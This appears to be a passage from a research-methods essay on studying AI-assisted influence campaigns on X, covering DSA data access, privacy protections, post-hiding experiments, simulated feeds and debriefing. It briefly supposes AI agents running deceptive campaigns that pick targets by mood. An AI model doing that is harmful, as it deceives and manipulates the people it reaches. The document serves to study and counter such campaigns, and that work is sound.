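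The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to data from the largest platforms. Under Article 40(12), eligible researchers can get data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in providing this access. In mid-July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, although the board of national regulators that advises the Commission had called it "overall inadequate". *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes the plan. X promised free access, faster decisions and "appropriate volumes of data", a phrase it did not define. It has six months to carry out the plan, so the new system may not be fully working in late 2026.

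X also agreed to state that its terms do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public posts (collecting them automatically from the website). Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could still block researchers' software, so this does not give them a right to scrape. Anyone else has had to pay for access, with one commercial tier costing $5,000 a month.

Even with access to public posts, the study would still need the panel's own record of its feeds. Bekavac and Palmieri compared the posts shown to test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during two elections with what the platforms' research tools returned. The Instagram tool's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and about twice that share of political posts did. The tools also left out labels marking content as AI-generated. If X's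 tool loses removed posts in the same way, a campaign's posts could be gone before the researchers receive the list of accounts.

Article 40(4) covers data that is not public, such as which users a post reached. Researchers have to apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status. According to the European Commission (2025), they must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks and publish their results free of charge. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles requests about X because the company's European base is in Dublin. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it tells applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough. Applicants who want to study exposure could show that public data is not enough.

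The study's subject should qualify too. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists systemic risks that include negative effects on elections and civic discourse, and serious harm to people's mental well-being. But the Act concerns risks within the EU, so it would be of little use for studying a panel of Americans.

Regulators had received 49 applications through this route by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A researcher who applied today could not count on getting the data in time for a particular election.

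Researchers may eventually be able to ask an AI company for data in the same way. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI must, among other duties, give researchers access to data. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It is unclear whether this access would extend to records of banned operators. OpenAI could argue that these records have nothing to do with ChatGPT as a search engine, or that releasing them would teach other operators how to avoid detection.

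Privacy is a problem even when every panel member consents. A feed contains posts by friends who never joined the study, some from protected accounts, and it can reveal a person's politics, religion or illnesses. The extension could keep the text encrypted on the participant's computer and send only account numbers, times and the hostility scores the researchers need for matching. A small classifier on the same computer could produce those scores for the rest of the feed. Once the list of accounts arrived, the extension would release the text of only those accounts' posts.

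The list also needs protection, because publishing it could brand a real activist a foreign agent if she were included by mistake. An AI company could give the researchers account names without the operators' prompts, and the researchers could keep the names private until the account holders have had a chance to object.

### Testing effects without releasing propaganda

A researcher could get a clearer result by running a fake campaign on X and choosing its targets at random. But those people would be taking part without their consent, which was a central objection to the Reddit experiment. Other users could also spread the campaign's falsehoods beyond the study.

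Researchers could instead hide suspected campaign posts from randomly chosen people. Panel members would agree to let the extension hide some posts from their feeds. Among members whose feeds contain posts by suspected campaign accounts, the extension would hide those posts for a random half and the same number of posts by other strangers for the rest. Nobody would see more propaganda than they otherwise would, and because the groups are chosen at random, even an AI agent that picked its targets by their mood would not bias the comparison.

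This design needs more people than the matched design, because both groups have to come from people the campaign reaches. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take about 12,540 such people, or a panel of about 340,000 if the campaign reaches 3.7% of it. The extension also has to act while the campaign is live, before anyone has confirmed which accounts belong to it. If only 60% of the suspected accounts do, the number of reached people needed rises to about 35,000.

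Hiding posts may also not reverse the effects they have already had, just as switching off X's algorithm did not reverse its effects. An experiment that hides posts would work best if it began soon after the campaign did, or if it measured momentary anger, which seems to fade fast.

The researchers would still be letting half of the participants see posts that the researchers suspect are deceptive. That is easier to defend than writing the posts, but they should hide anything likely to cause immediate harm, such as a false voting date, from all participants. They should also report the accounts to X without waiting for the study to finish, even though a takedown would end it early.

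Researchers can test a whole campaign on a simulated feed. Participants agree to use a copy of X on which some accounts may be automated and may mislead them. The researchers can then vary how many accounts repeat a claim, whether they reply to people and whether an AI chooses its targets. Everyone in the campaign group has contact with these accounts, so the study doesn't need a large panel. If heavy contact had an effect of 0.2 SD, about 390 people per group would be enough to detect it.

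But people who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than usual, and people who are paid to read a feed may pay it more attention. Suspicion would make the measured effect too small and extra attention would make it too large, and nobody knows which error is larger. Simulated feeds are better for comparing tactics, such as three agreeing accounts against one, than for estimating what a campaign does to people on X. Hiding real posts is a better way to estimate that, if researchers can recruit enough people.

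In both kinds of experiment, the researchers should debrief participants by telling them which posts came from fake accounts, correcting the false claims and letting them withdraw their data. The final survey must come before the debriefing, which may itself change people's feelings. Someone who learns that a foreign operator has fooled her may become angrier or trust elections less. A correction may not completely remove a false belief, so the researchers could ask about the claims again a few weeks later and send a further correction to anyone who still believed them.
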